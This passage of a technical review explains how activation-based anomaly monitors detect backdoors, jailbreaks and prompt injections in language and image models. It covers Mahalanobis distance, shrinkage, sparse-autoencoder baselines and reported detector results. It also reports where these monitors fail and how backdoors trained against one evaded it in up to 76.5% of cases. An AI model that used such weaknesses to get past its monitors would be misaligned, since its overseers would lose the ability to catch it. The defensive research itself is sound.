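| Cross-attention maps | How strongly each image position draws on each token | At every denoising step |
| Noise prediction | The network's estimate of the noise in the current code | At every denoising step |
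| Latent code | The partly denoised image in compressed form | At every step, and finally just before decoding |

A check on the text embedding can stop a request before the model draws anything, and one on the attention maps can stop it partway. A check on the final code can only withhold the picture. If the code has 64 × 64 positions with 4 numbers each, recording it takes 16,384 numbers per step, or about 819,000 over 50 steps. Recording the noise predictions as well doubles the total.

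The text influences the image mainly through cross-attention, so cross-attention maps are a natural signal to record when looking for a backdoor. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) tracks the map for the token that marks the end of the prompt. Attention to this token fades as denoising proceeds, and it fades more slowly when the prompt contains a trigger. The monitor scores how the map changes over the denoising steps.

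*BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark, describes another sign. In a normal prompt, each word's map reflects the word's meaning, but when a trigger is present, the maps for different words become alike, perhaps because the trigger determines the whole picture. The benchmark also compares how strongly individual neurons respond to clean and triggered prompts over 50 denoising steps. An operator who doesn't know the trigger can't make that comparison directly, but could use the clean responses as a baseline.

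*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) multiplies the model's cross-attention by a series of factors and records how the model's response shifts. The shift differs between normal and triggered prompts. This test takes extra computation, whereas the model produces its ordinary cross-attention maps anyway.

All these signs depend on how the backdoor works. A trigger that changes only one object in the picture might leave most attention maps looking normal. The methods may also need adapting for transformer-based generators.

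An operator without access to a generator's internals can still monitor the images it produces. Binda, Paneta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safeguarding Generative AI Applications in Preclinical Imaging through Hybrid Anomaly Detection* for a system that makes synthetic X-rays of mice from photographs. They had trained the generator on only 1,428 pairs of poses and X-rays, and it often failed on unusual samples.

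One of their detectors fits a baseline to simple image statistics, such as the median and variance, and flags images that this baseline makes improbable. The other converts each image into a vector with CLIP, a separate model trained on pictures and captions. It then rebuilds the vector using only the main directions in which the training images vary. The squared error is the anomaly score:

$$\text{score} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

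where x is the CLIP vector and x̂ is the rebuilt version. Binda and colleagues show examples of flagged images but give no detection or false alarm rates. Their aim is quality control, so an unusual but harmless sample is something they want to flag.

### How much to store

Abdelnabi and colleagues list activation storage among the main demands of their project. For a model the size of Llama 3 8B, the activation for one token at one layer has 4,096 numbers. At 2 bytes each, that is 8,192 bytes per layer, or about 262 kB per token over all 32 layers. A million tokens would take about 262 GB. If those tokens came from 1,000 prompts, keeping only the last token of each prompt would reduce the total to about 262 MB, and also keeping only four layers would reduce it to about 33 MB.

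## Fitting the baseline and measuring distance from it

After recording activations on trusted inputs, an operator has to summarise them. The most common baseline consists of the average activation and the covariance matrix, a table of how much the entries vary and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance uses both to measure how far a new activation is from the baseline. It is hard to use well because activations have thousands of entries and operators may have only a few hundred trusted examples.

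### The Mahalanobis distance in two dimensions

In a simple example, a model's activations have two entries. On trusted inputs, each entry averages 0 and has a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of 1. The two entries have a correlation of 0.9, so when one is high, the other usually is too. On a graph, the trusted activations form a narrow ellipse that slopes upwards.

Suppose two new inputs produce the activations (2, 2) and (2, −2). In ordinary distance, both lie 2.83 from the average. But (2, 2) lies along the length of the ellipse, where trusted activations also fall, while (2, −2) lies far out to one side. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

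$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Here μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix. The diagonal of Σ holds each entry's variance (its standard deviation squared), and the other cells hold the covariance of each pair of entries. In this example,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D^2 = \frac{x_1^2 - 1.8\,x_1x_2 + x_2^2}{0.19}$$

The distance is 2.05 for (2, 2) and 8.94 for (2, −2). Measuring along the axes of the ellipse gives the same results. The trusted activations have a standard deviation of 1.38 along the long axis and 0.32 along the short axis, so 2.83 is about two standard deviations along the long axis and about nine along the short one.

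Some monitors use a diagonal version, which sets every covariance to zero and so needs only an average and a variance for each entry. However, it gives both points a distance of 2.83, so the distance doesn't separate them.

### What changes in thousands of dimensions

Suppose that activations have 4,096 entries and follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution on trusted inputs, and that the operator knows the covariance exactly. Each independent direction then adds 1 on average to the squared distance, so the squared distance for trusted inputs averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90.

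Suppose an attack shifts the activation by five standard deviations in one direction. A linear probe for that direction would separate attacks from harmless inputs almost perfectly. But the shift adds only 25 to the squared distance on average, which is small compared with the normal variation of 90. At a false positive rate of 5%, the monitor would catch about 9% of these attacks.

In 20 dimensions, the squared distance averages 20 with a standard deviation of about 6, so an extra 25 stands out. At the same false positive rate, the monitor would catch about 88% of the attacks.

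Real activations aren't Gaussian, and an attack can shift them in many directions at once. Shifts of five standard deviations in each of 20 directions would add 500 to the squared distance, which is easy to detect even in 4,096 dimensions. The Mahalanobis distance therefore suits threats that change a lot of the model's internal state.

One response is to reduce the number of dimensions first. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which trusted activations vary most, and the operator keeps only the first few. *TrajGuard* (2026), a jailbreak detector, computes Mahalanobis distances in such a reduced space, though it also fits a second distribution to malicious examples.

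PCA can discard the direction that reveals an anomaly. In the two-dimensional example, PCA with one component would keep only the long axis of the ellipse, so the point (2, −2) would land exactly on the average and score 0. This problem may be common, since *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) reports that the clearest signs of an attack appear in dimensions that vary little on clean inputs. Rewriting activations as sparse features is another way to make a single change easier to see.

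### Too few examples for a full covariance

A covariance matrix for activation vectors with 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million distinct values, but recording one vector for each of 200 prompts gives only 819,200 numbers to estimate them from.

*Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) points out that a covariance estimated from n examples can show variation in at most n − 1 directions. With 200 examples, at least 3,897 directions have an estimated variance of exactly zero. The Mahalanobis formula divides by the variance, so the distance is undefined. In the paper's tests on spotting unfamiliar user requests, detection was poor when the covariance was estimated from 60 examples.

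Collecting more examples improves the variance estimates slowly. If the true variance is 1 in every direction and the operator has 8,192 examples, twice the number of dimensions, random-matrix theory predicts estimated variances from about 0.09 to 2.9. In the direction with the lowest estimate, the measured distance of a harmless deviation would be more than three times its true value.

Shrinkage makes the estimate usable by blending it with a much simpler matrix:

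$$\hat{\Sigma} = (1-\lambda)\,S + \lambda\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(S)}{d}\,I$$

S is the estimated covariance, d is the number of entries, and tr(S)/d is their average variance. The simpler matrix gives every entry this average variance and assumes no correlation between entries. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the simpler matrix.

In the two-dimensional example, a λ of 0.2 reduces the correlation from 0.9 to 0.72. The distances become 2.16 for (2, 2) and 5.35 for (2, −2), so the gap narrows, but the second point is still more than twice as far away as the first. At a λ of 1, both distances are 2.83.

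In 2004, Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf published a way to choose λ from the data. Their method estimates how much S would vary from one sample to another and compares that with how far S is from the simpler matrix. If sampling noise could explain most of the difference, λ is close to 1. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) used the method on six measurements with 150 examples. In one test λ was 0.79, so the data gave only weak evidence of correlations even with so few dimensions.

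A simpler fix is to add a fixed constant to every variance before inverting the matrix. Chen and colleagues did this for the plain Mahalanobis distance in their 2026 comparison of safety detectors.

With 200 examples, shrinkage assigns the same variance to every direction in which the sample has none. The distance is then defined everywhere, but in most directions it is Euclidean distance multiplied by a constant, because shrinkage can't recover information that the sample lacks.

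### Entries that dwarf the others

The entries of an activation can also differ greatly in size. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 5,000 texts through 24 open models. The largest value was 122 in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B. A typical entry in the same Gemma vector was about 31. Twenty of the 24 models had at least one "massive activation", an entry above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median size in its vector.

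Massive activations appear at very few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes them from outlier features, entries that are large at most tokens. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), massive activations concentrate at a single token position and barely change across inputs. A monitor that records only the last prompt token may therefore avoid them, but one that averages over all tokens will include them.

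For example, suppose an entry is 8,000 at the first token of every prompt and near 0 everywhere else. Its average is about 80 over a 100-token prompt and about 8 over a 1,000-token prompt. A baseline fitted to these averages would partly measure prompt length. Leaving the first token out of the average solves this.

Outlier entries can also account for most of the variance. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In models with such large values in their middle layers, one or two directions in those layers held between 50% and 90% of the variance. In Llama 3 8B, where values reached only 30 to 40, it took hundreds of directions to account for the same share. Ordinary distance in the models with very large values therefore measures little besides differences along those one or two directions.

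The Mahalanobis distance avoids this by dividing by each direction's variance, but shrinkage can bring the problem back. Suppose one of 4,096 entries has a variance of a million and the rest have a variance of 1. The average variance is about 245, so even a λ of 0.1 raises the variance of every ordinary entry from 1 to about 25, and a shift of five standard deviations counts as only one. Standardising each entry before estimating the covariance, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, fixes this.

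Diffusion transformers, the newer image generators, have massive activations too. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that the size of these activations depends mainly on the denoising step and hardly at all on the text prompt. A monitor for these generators should therefore have a separate baseline for each step it records.

### Other ways to score an activation

The Mahalanobis distance works best when trusted activations form one roughly elliptical cloud. Other scores make different assumptions:

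| Score | What normal activations should look like | An anomaly it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | One elliptical cloud | A point in a gap between two clusters |
| Gaussian mixture | Several elliptical clouds | A broken correlation, if the clouds are diagonal |
| Local outlier factor | Each point has neighbours at a typical spacing | A shift in one of thousands of directions |
| Reconstruction error | Points lie close to a simpler surface | A distant point on that surface |
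| Angular deviation | Points have a typical angle to a reference direction | A change that leaves the angle the same |
| Likelihood | Familiar inputs are more probable than unfamiliar ones | An input simpler than the normal data |

Suppose a service handles both code and conversation, and one measurement is around −5 for code and 5 for conversation. The overall average is 0, where no normal input lies. An input at 0 would get a Mahalanobis distance of 0 and look normal.

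A Gaussian mixture avoids this by fitting several clouds. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the mixture assigns to the new activation. In their safety comparison, Chen and colleagues used clouds with diagonal covariances, which need far less data but ignore correlations within each cloud. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* fits one cloud with a shrunk covariance to each harmless dataset and measures the distance from the new activation to the nearest one. It then subtracts the distance to the nearest malicious dataset, so it needs examples of attacks.

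The local outlier factor compares an activation only with its nearest neighbours, so it assumes nothing about the overall shape of the data. A score near 1 is normal, and a much higher one suggests an outlier. The operator has to keep the trusted activations so that the method can search them for neighbours. High dimension weakens this score too. For standardised Gaussian data in 4,096 dimensions, two random activations are about 90.5 apart, give or take 1, and a five-sigma shift in one direction adds only about 0.14. EleutherAI still got slightly better averages from this score than from the Mahalanobis distance.

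Reconstruction error measures how badly a compressed description reproduces an activation. With PCA and one component, the description keeps only the position along the ellipse's long axis. It reproduces (2, 2) exactly and gives (2, −2) a squared error of 8. But it also reproduces (20, 20) exactly, though no normal activation lies near that point. Autoencoders and VAEs can learn curved surfaces instead of flat ones, but they have the same weakness.

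Chaudhary and Barez (2025), in *SafetyNet*, compared these methods on two backdoored models, using last-token activations from layer 9. These are the AUROCs:

| Score | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| PCA reconstruction error | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| VAE reconstruction error | 0.90 | 0.78 |

The Mahalanobis distance was the worst method on Llama 2 and the best on Llama 3. The 0.38 means that PCA usually reproduced triggered inputs better than normal ones. The two models had different triggers and training data, so the reversal may be due more to the backdoors than to the models.

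Chaudhary and Barez recommend combining the methods and raising an alarm when any one of them flags an input. The combination caught all triggered inputs on both models, but its AUROC on Llama 3 was only 0.66. If the detection rate and the AUROC describe the same score, the combination must also have flagged at least a third of normal inputs.

Angular deviation ignores the length of an activation, which tends to grow from layer to layer, and considers only its direction. LatentBiopsy, the detector in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, finds the direction c in which the activations of 200 safe prompts vary most, and measures the angle between c and each new activation x:

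$$\theta(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{x \cdot c}{\lVert x \rVert}\right)$$

The method fits a one-dimensional Gaussian to the angles for safe prompts and gives a high score to any angle far from their average in either direction. In the Qwen3.5-0.8B models, safe prompts averaged 67° and harmful ones 103°. In the Qwen2.5-0.5B models, harmful prompts had the smaller average angle, so a detector that flagged only large angles would have failed.

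LatentBiopsy got AUROCs of 0.937 to 0.964 on six variants of these two small models. Choosing the best layer using the harmful test prompts inflates these scores slightly, although every layer scored above 0.88. The method could work less well in other models if their activations contain outlier entries. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that such entries make the activations of unrelated tokens point in nearly the same direction, which leaves little variation in the angles.

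The last option is to estimate how probable an input is under a model trained on normal data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that this can fail badly for images. They trained image generators on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The generators assigned higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers, which were not in their training data, than to CIFAR-10 images.

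An anomalous input can be closer to the average than normal data is. In standard Gaussian data with 4,096 dimensions, the average is the most probable single point, but samples almost never fall near it because their squared distance from it is close to 4,096. An unfamiliar input whose entries vary half as much as usual has a squared distance of about 1,024, roughly 34 standard deviations below normal. A monitor that raises an alarm only for large distances would rate this input as exceptionally safe, so it is worth setting a lower limit as well.

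For text, likelihood filters can catch the gibberish that some automated jailbreaks add to a prompt, because a language model gives it low probability. However, *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* notes that fluent jailbreaks get past these filters.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) tried three other general-purpose detectors on the same features. An isolation forest, which looks for points that a few random splits can separate from the rest, averaged 0.938 over three kinds of jailbreak. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data, averaged 0.878, and PCA averaged 0.814.

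The choice of score matters, but an operator without examples of attacks can't tell which will work best. A Mahalanobis distance on standardised entries, with shrinkage, is a sensible starting point because its failures are the easiest to predict.

### Combining scores across layers

A monitor that records several layers also has to combine their scores. DAN, the 2022 detector, takes the largest distance over all layers. Its early results were strong, but they did not carry over to a newer model when Hu, Ding and colleagues retested it on text classifiers in *DUP*. With a nonsense word as the trigger in film reviews, DAN's AUROC was 0.910 on BERT but only 0.622 on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

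Hu and colleagues use only the three layers where the classes of clean text separate best, and fit a shrunk covariance for each. They add a second score that measures how much a single direction dominates the changes from layer to layer. Their method averaged 0.981 across three datasets, four attacks and four models, compared with 0.841 for DAN. But choosing layers this way requires text with class labels, which an operator doesn't normally have for a model that generates open-ended text.

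### A complete example: Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

Min, Pham and Sun introduced Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF) in April 2026. It uses every layer and doesn't need class labels, attack examples or a second model. The idea is that a clean prompt changes the model's internal state smoothly from layer to layer, whereas an attack causes abrupt jumps.

The operator fits the baseline on 200 clean prompts:

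1. For each prompt, record the last token's activation at every layer during prefill.
2. Subtract each activation from the one at the next layer, which gives the change δ at each layer.
3. For every entry of every δ, calculate the average μ and standard deviation σ over the 200 prompts.
4. For each prompt and layer, compute a diagonal Mahalanobis distance:

$$s_\ell = \left\lVert \frac{\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} \right\rVert$$

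5. Standardise these distances within each layer, so that one layer's normal variation counts as much as another's. For Llama 3 8B, each prompt now has 32 numbers.
6. Estimate the covariance of the 32 numbers with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, and use it to compute one Mahalanobis distance D per prompt.
7. Remove one prompt at a time, estimate the covariance from the other 199, and score the removed prompt. Set the threshold so that 10% of these scores exceed it.

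For a new prompt, the software repeats the calculation with the stored averages and covariance. If D is above the threshold, it returns a fixed refusal instead of the model's answer.

This design can work with limited data because a full covariance for 32 numbers has only 528 distinct values, which 200 examples can estimate reasonably well. Its drawback is that the diagonal distance at step 4 ignores correlations and sums over thousands of entries, so a shift in one entry would barely change a layer's score.

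Min and colleagues expect the final step to catch attacks that cause moderate deviations in many correlated layers. The two-dimensional example suggests that this depends on how much the deviations break the usual relationship between layers. If two layers have a correlation of 0.9 and both score 2, D is only 2.05. If one scores 2 and the other −2, D is 8.94.

#### Results on backdoors

Min and colleagues tested seven kinds of backdoor trigger in four models. The triggers included a nonsense word, a false date and text rewritten in a biblical style. Each trigger caused the model either to refuse a harmless request or to reply "You are stupid!", which makes 56 combinations. Without the monitor, almost all of the attacks worked. These are the averages with it:

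| Model | Attacks that still succeeded | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.2% | 12.5% |

The averages for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3 each leave out one combination, in which the backdoor used several alternative triggers and made the model insulting. That attack still succeeded 77.5% of the time on Qwen2.5-14B and 77% on Llama 3. Including these cases raises the averages to 6.8% and 9.4%.

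Min and colleagues excluded them because the models also misbehaved on clean prompts, so normal and triggered activations nearly overlapped. This exclusion is reasonable for testing whether LCF can find hidden backdoors, and ordinary testing would probably reveal a model that insults people without a trigger. But if an operator fitted a baseline to such a model without checking its answers, the monitor would treat misbehaviour as normal.

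Some of the included cases also had weak results. On Llama 3, 30% of attacks succeeded for one refusal backdoor that combined several triggers, and 12% succeeded for another that used a single nonsense word.

The researchers also simulated an attacker who knows about LCF and trains the backdoor to keep D low. Under mild pressure, the monitor caught every triggered prompt for all three backdoors tested. Under the strongest pressure, the backdoors evaded it in 76.5%, 16.5% and 4% of cases. A version of the monitor that used only one late layer was far easier to evade. Under intermediate pressure, the three backdoors evaded that version in 35%, 97% and 98.5% of cases.

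#### Results on jailbreaks and injections

Min and colleagues tested jailbreak detection on the same four models without backdoors. LCF caught 92% to 100% of prompts that told the model to act as an unrestricted AI, 62% to 100% of softer role-play prompts, and 65.5% to 99% of prompts ending in computer-generated gibberish.

Plain harmful requests were harder to detect. LCF flagged 92% of them on Qwen2.5-14B but only 27% on Llama 3, where its AUROC was 0.647. A supervised detector that also used Llama 3's internal states reached an AUROC of 0.986 on the same requests. Those states therefore contained evidence of harm, but LCF mostly responded to the strange framing of a jailbreak. It might well flag harmless role-play requests too, because they share much of that framing.

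The injection tests used emails and programming questions. Each setting had its own baseline, fitted to 80 of its 100 clean texts, because a baseline fitted to general instructions did not transfer. LCF caught every injected plain-language instruction in both settings and on all four models. It also caught all the malicious code injected into emails, but on Llama 3 it caught only 43% of the malicious code injected into programming questions, where, unlike in emails, code is ordinary.

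In one example on Llama 3, a clean email about a payment scored 3.52, below the threshold of 5.15, and the same email scored 19.02 with an added instruction to answer in cipher. But the added text also included a bracketed heading that labeled it as an embedded instruction for the assistant. Kale and Vishwanath's probes flagged nearly all harmless notices that were formatted like attacks, so some of LCF's perfect score may come from the formatting. Length doesn't seem to explain the higher scores, since longer injections raised the score less than shorter ones.

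LCF also can't predict whether a model will get a fact wrong. Its AUROC was between 0.475 and 0.58 on questions about common misconceptions. Such questions aren't necessarily unusual when the model processes them.

#### Where each threat appears

Jailbreaks caused their largest deviations in early layers, mostly the first six, though for role-play prompts these extended to about layer 12. Injections were clearest around the middle of the network, and backdoors usually in the later half. Min and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and there are exceptions. On Llama 3, the best layer for finding a backdoor was in the middle third for seven of the 14 combinations. Plain-language injections in programming questions were clearest in late layers in three of the four models.

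A monitor that used only the third-from-last layer did slightly better than LCF on Gemma, where 0.1% of backdoor attacks succeeded. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, 14.2% succeeded against the single-layer monitor, compared with 0.9% against LCF.

#### More false alarms than intended

In every group of tests, LCF flagged more than its target of 10% of harmless prompts. The average rates were 12% to 16% for backdoors, 13% to 22% for jailbreaks and 13% to 19% for injections, which would be a heavy burden on a busy service.

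Min and colleagues attribute the excess to chance variation in a sample of 200. But chance alone should have put some of these averages below 10%, so the procedure may be partly responsible. As they describe it, step 7 recalculates only the covariance of the layer scores, so each removed prompt still contributes to the averages and standard deviations used at step 4. This makes the calibration prompts look slightly more normal than new prompts do, and the threshold is therefore too low. Setting the threshold on clean prompts that were not used to fit the baseline would avoid the problem.

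## Building the baseline on sparse features

Nearly all of the thousands of entries in a raw activation vary from input to input, but most features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are zero for any given input. If similar inputs activate the same few features, a monitor can describe each group of inputs by its average values on those features, without estimating a covariance matrix. Nobody needs to know what the features mean, because the monitor uses them only as coordinates.

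Chen and colleagues at ETH Zurich built their 2026 safety detectors this way. The detectors work, but on average they are only slightly more accurate than a plain Mahalanobis distance on raw activations.

### From an activation to features and back

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,a + b_E), \qquad \hat{a} = W_D\,z + b_D$$

Here a is the activation, z is the list of feature values and â is the rebuilt activation. For each feature, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, adds a constant, and replaces negative results with zero (ReLU). The decoder multiplies each active feature's value by that feature's direction and adds up the results.

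Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise the average of

$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

over the recorded activations. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and a larger λ in the second pushes features more strongly to zero.

A value of λ that suits one model may not suit another. With λ at 0.01, Chen and colleagues got an average of 66 active features on Llama 3 8B but 393 on GPT-oss-20B, whose activations are much larger. They needed a λ of 700 to bring GPT-oss down to 48. The number of active features is therefore a better basis for comparing SAEs than λ.

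Researchers usually train SAEs on activations from a large body of text, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes. Chen and colleagues trained theirs using only safe examples, which took less than five minutes on one GPU. But nothing in this training pushes the SAE to learn a feature for something that never occurs in safe data.

### Similar inputs share features

Local sparsity means that a group of similar inputs uses few features in total. This is a stronger condition than each input using few features, since 50 inputs with 16 active features each could use 800 different ones between them. Chen and colleagues define it as

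$$s_{\text{loc}} = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \bigcup_{x' \in N_r(x)} \phi(x') \right| \ll d$$

where φ(x′) is the set of features active on input x′, N_r(x) is the set of safe inputs within a distance r of x, and d is the number of features in the SAE. In words, take a typical safe input, collect every feature that is active on any of its neighbours, and count them. The count should be far below d.

The idea comes from *Specialization after Generalization* by Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025), who trained an SAE with 4,096 features on CLIP vectors of photographs, with 16 features active per photograph. A photograph's 50 nearest neighbours used about 180 different features in total, compared with 800 if they had shared none. About 40 of these features were enough to classify the photograph as accurately as the full vector.

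Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. Across all safe data, 72 principal directions accounted for 90% of the variance in Llama 3's SAE features. Within clusters of similar inputs, the median was 22 directions, using only the features most often active in each cluster. As with any use of PCA, the sign of an attack may still lie in the remaining 10%.

### FreqMask-KM on a toy example

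The simpler of the two detectors is FreqMask-KM, named after its frequency mask and the k-means clustering method. Suppose an SAE has six features and the operator has four safe replies, two containing code and two containing conversation:

| Safe reply | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | F6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code A | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Code B | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conversation A | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
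| Conversation B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The operator fits the baseline in six steps:

1. Record the activation at the last token of each safe reply and pass it through the encoder. This gives the rows of the table.
2. Group the rows with k-means, which looks for a chosen number of clusters whose members lie close to their cluster's average. With two clusters, it separates code from conversation.
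3. Average each cluster to get its centre. The code centre is (5, 2, 0, 0, 0.5, 0) and the conversation centre is (0, 0, 3, 4, 0, 0).
4. Mark each feature as active or inactive on each reply, ignoring its value.
5. Calculate how often each feature is active over all the safe replies. F1 to F4 are each active half the time, F5 a quarter of the time and F6 never.
6. Keep the k most frequent features. With k = 4, this mask keeps F1 to F4, and it is the same for both clusters.

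Now suppose a new reply arrives, and the encoder gives (9, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0). The software finds the nearest centre using all six features. The reply is 5.7 from the code centre and 11.9 from the conversation centre, so the software compares it with code. It then adds up the absolute differences over the features in the mask:

$$s(x) = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{mask}} \lvert z_j - \mu_j \rvert = \lvert 9-5 \rvert + \lvert 6-2 \rvert = 8$$

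where μ is the nearest centre. Each of the four safe replies scores 1, so a threshold of 3 would flag the new one.

This reply activates the same features as ordinary code, but more strongly. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in real harmful replies. They compared the features active on most safe replies in a cluster with those active on most harmful replies assigned to it. In the median cluster, at least 94% of the features typical of either group were typical of both, so the score depended mainly on how strongly features were active.

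However, they made this comparison only within the mask, which keeps the features most common in safe data. Both the comparison and the detector could therefore easily miss a feature that only harmful replies activate. In the toy example, a reply with the features (5, 2, 0, 0, 0, 7) scores 0, although F6 was never active on a safe reply.

### Learning a mask for each cluster

The second detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, starts from the same kind of clusters but learns a separate mask for each. Training keeps the features needed to rebuild the safe activations in that cluster and penalises larger masks. It then fits a low-rank adapter, a small correction to the encoder and decoder, for each cluster. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error:

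$$s(x) = \left\lVert a - D_c\big(m_c \odot E_c(a)\big) \right\rVert_2$$

E_c and D_c are the corrected encoder and decoder for cluster c, and m_c is a list of ones and zeros that switches off features outside the mask.

This score can rise on the reply that FreqMask-KM missed. A mask learned from the code replies would leave out F6, so the rebuilt activation would lack F6's contribution and the error would be large. Fitting takes longer, about an hour on one GPU instead of ten minutes. The adapter also lowered accuracy on two models, and Chen and colleagues turned it off for those.

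### The test

Chen and colleagues tested six models: Qwen2-1.5B, Ministral 8B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B, GPT-oss-20B and Gemma 4 26B. For each model, they recorded one activation per example at the last token of its own reply, so these detectors score a finished answer.

They had about 206,000 safe examples per model. These included maths, programming and general instructions, along with the safe parts of the three benchmarks that supplied the harmful examples. They fitted the detectors on 80% of the safe examples and kept the rest for testing.

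The harmful examples, about 314,000 per model, came from BeaverTails (requests for harmful content), ToxiGen (toxic and hateful language) and HarmBench (attacks generated by eight methods). The safe data included the models' refusals of HarmBench attacks, so a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising which benchmark a prompt came from. But the baseline therefore covered harmless material from the same sources as the attacks, and an operator facing a new kind of attack might not have such material.

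### A very small gain over plain methods

These are the averages over the five larger models:

| Method | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| FreqMask-KM | 0.904 | 47% |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | 0.909 | 62% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.893 | 48% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.903 | 61% |
| Supervised linear probe | 0.986 | 94% |

FreqMask-KM beat the Gaussian mixture by 0.001 and the Mahalanobis distance by 0.011. At an FPR of 5%, it caught slightly fewer harmful replies than the Mahalanobis distance did. LearnedMask-LoRA had the best averages of the detectors trained without harmful examples, but it led the Gaussian mixture by only 0.006 in AUROC and about one percentage point in TPR, and the mixture did better on Qwen3 and GPT-oss. These results give an operator who already has a working Mahalanobis or mixture baseline little reason to replace it.

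The probe's advantage is much larger. Out of 1,000 harmful replies, it would miss about 57, while LearnedMask-LoRA would miss about 385 and FreqMask-KM about 528. Across the five models, the two sparse methods had TPRs of 26% to 72%, compared with 91% to 96% for the probe. On the smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B, neither sparse method reached an AUROC of 0.80.

Sparse features helped CVDD, a weaker method, much more. CVDD is a neural network that learns several centres for normal data. Its average score rose from 0.692 on raw activations to 0.806 on SAE features, still well below the score of the plain Mahalanobis distance.

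The Mahalanobis distance may have done so well because it had plenty of data. With about 165,000 examples and at most 4,096 entries per activation, it had at least 40 examples per dimension. A sparse baseline might have a bigger advantage with only a few hundred trusted examples, but this study didn't test that. An operator with so few examples would probably need an SAE trained on other text.

EleutherAI used such an SAE, trained on the base version of Llama 3.1, to count new features on the quirky models. A diagonal Mahalanobis distance on the same features did not clearly improve on raw activations either.

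The gain was larger in one test on image classifiers. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained an SAE at each of several layers. They measured the angle between an image's feature vector and the average feature vector of its predicted class. On a vision transformer, this method's average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar kinds of image was 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the next best method, a Mahalanobis detector. On ResNet-50, an older design, its lead over the next best method was only 0.003.

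Some of the gain on the transformer may come from using several layers. When the researchers gave the same intermediate layers to a nearest-neighbour detector, it improved more than their method did. Their method also depends on predicted classes, which a text generator doesn't have. Chen and colleagues' clusters take the place of classes.

### Was local sparsity responsible?

FreqMask-KM uses one mask for all clusters. Chen and colleagues also tried picking the most frequent features separately in each cluster, which follows the idea of local sparsity more closely, but the average AUROC was only 0.790. This result is hard to reconcile with their argument that any reasonable way of finding the relevant features should work.

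This may be because a mask fitted only to code tends to leave out conversational features, so it can miss a reply that mixes code and conversation in an unusual way.

Removing the global mask lowered the AUROC from 0.900 to 0.781 on GPT-oss and from 0.856 to 0.766 on Gemma, but changed it by at most 0.014 on the other four models. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models pack more concepts into each activation, which makes the useful features harder to isolate without a mask. They also construct a mathematical example in which many weak, irrelevant features make an unmasked score no better than guessing, while a masked score separates the classes perfectly. The example proves that a mask can help, but real activations may not have this structure.

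### Settings chosen with harmful examples

The operator of FreqMask-KM must choose the number of clusters and the mask size. Chen and colleagues tried several combinations for each model and selected the one with the highest AUROC, which can't be calculated without harmful examples. They tuned the competing methods the same way, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but all the scores are probably higher than an operator without harmful examples would get.

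The choice can matter a great deal:

- On Qwen3, with 100 clusters, a mask of 50 features gave an AUROC of 0.378 and a mask of 200 gave 0.915.
- On Gemma, also with 100 clusters, a mask of 50 gave 0.820 and a mask of 200 gave 0.549.
- On Ministral, 50 clusters gave 0.914, while 25 and 100 clusters both gave about 0.77. Chen and colleagues have no explanation for this.

They chose the layer by a general rule, without tuning it, but the layer also affected performance. On HarmBench with Llama 3, the AUROC was 0.956 at layer 25 and 0.799 at layer 24, with every other setting unchanged.

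### Unfamiliar but harmless text

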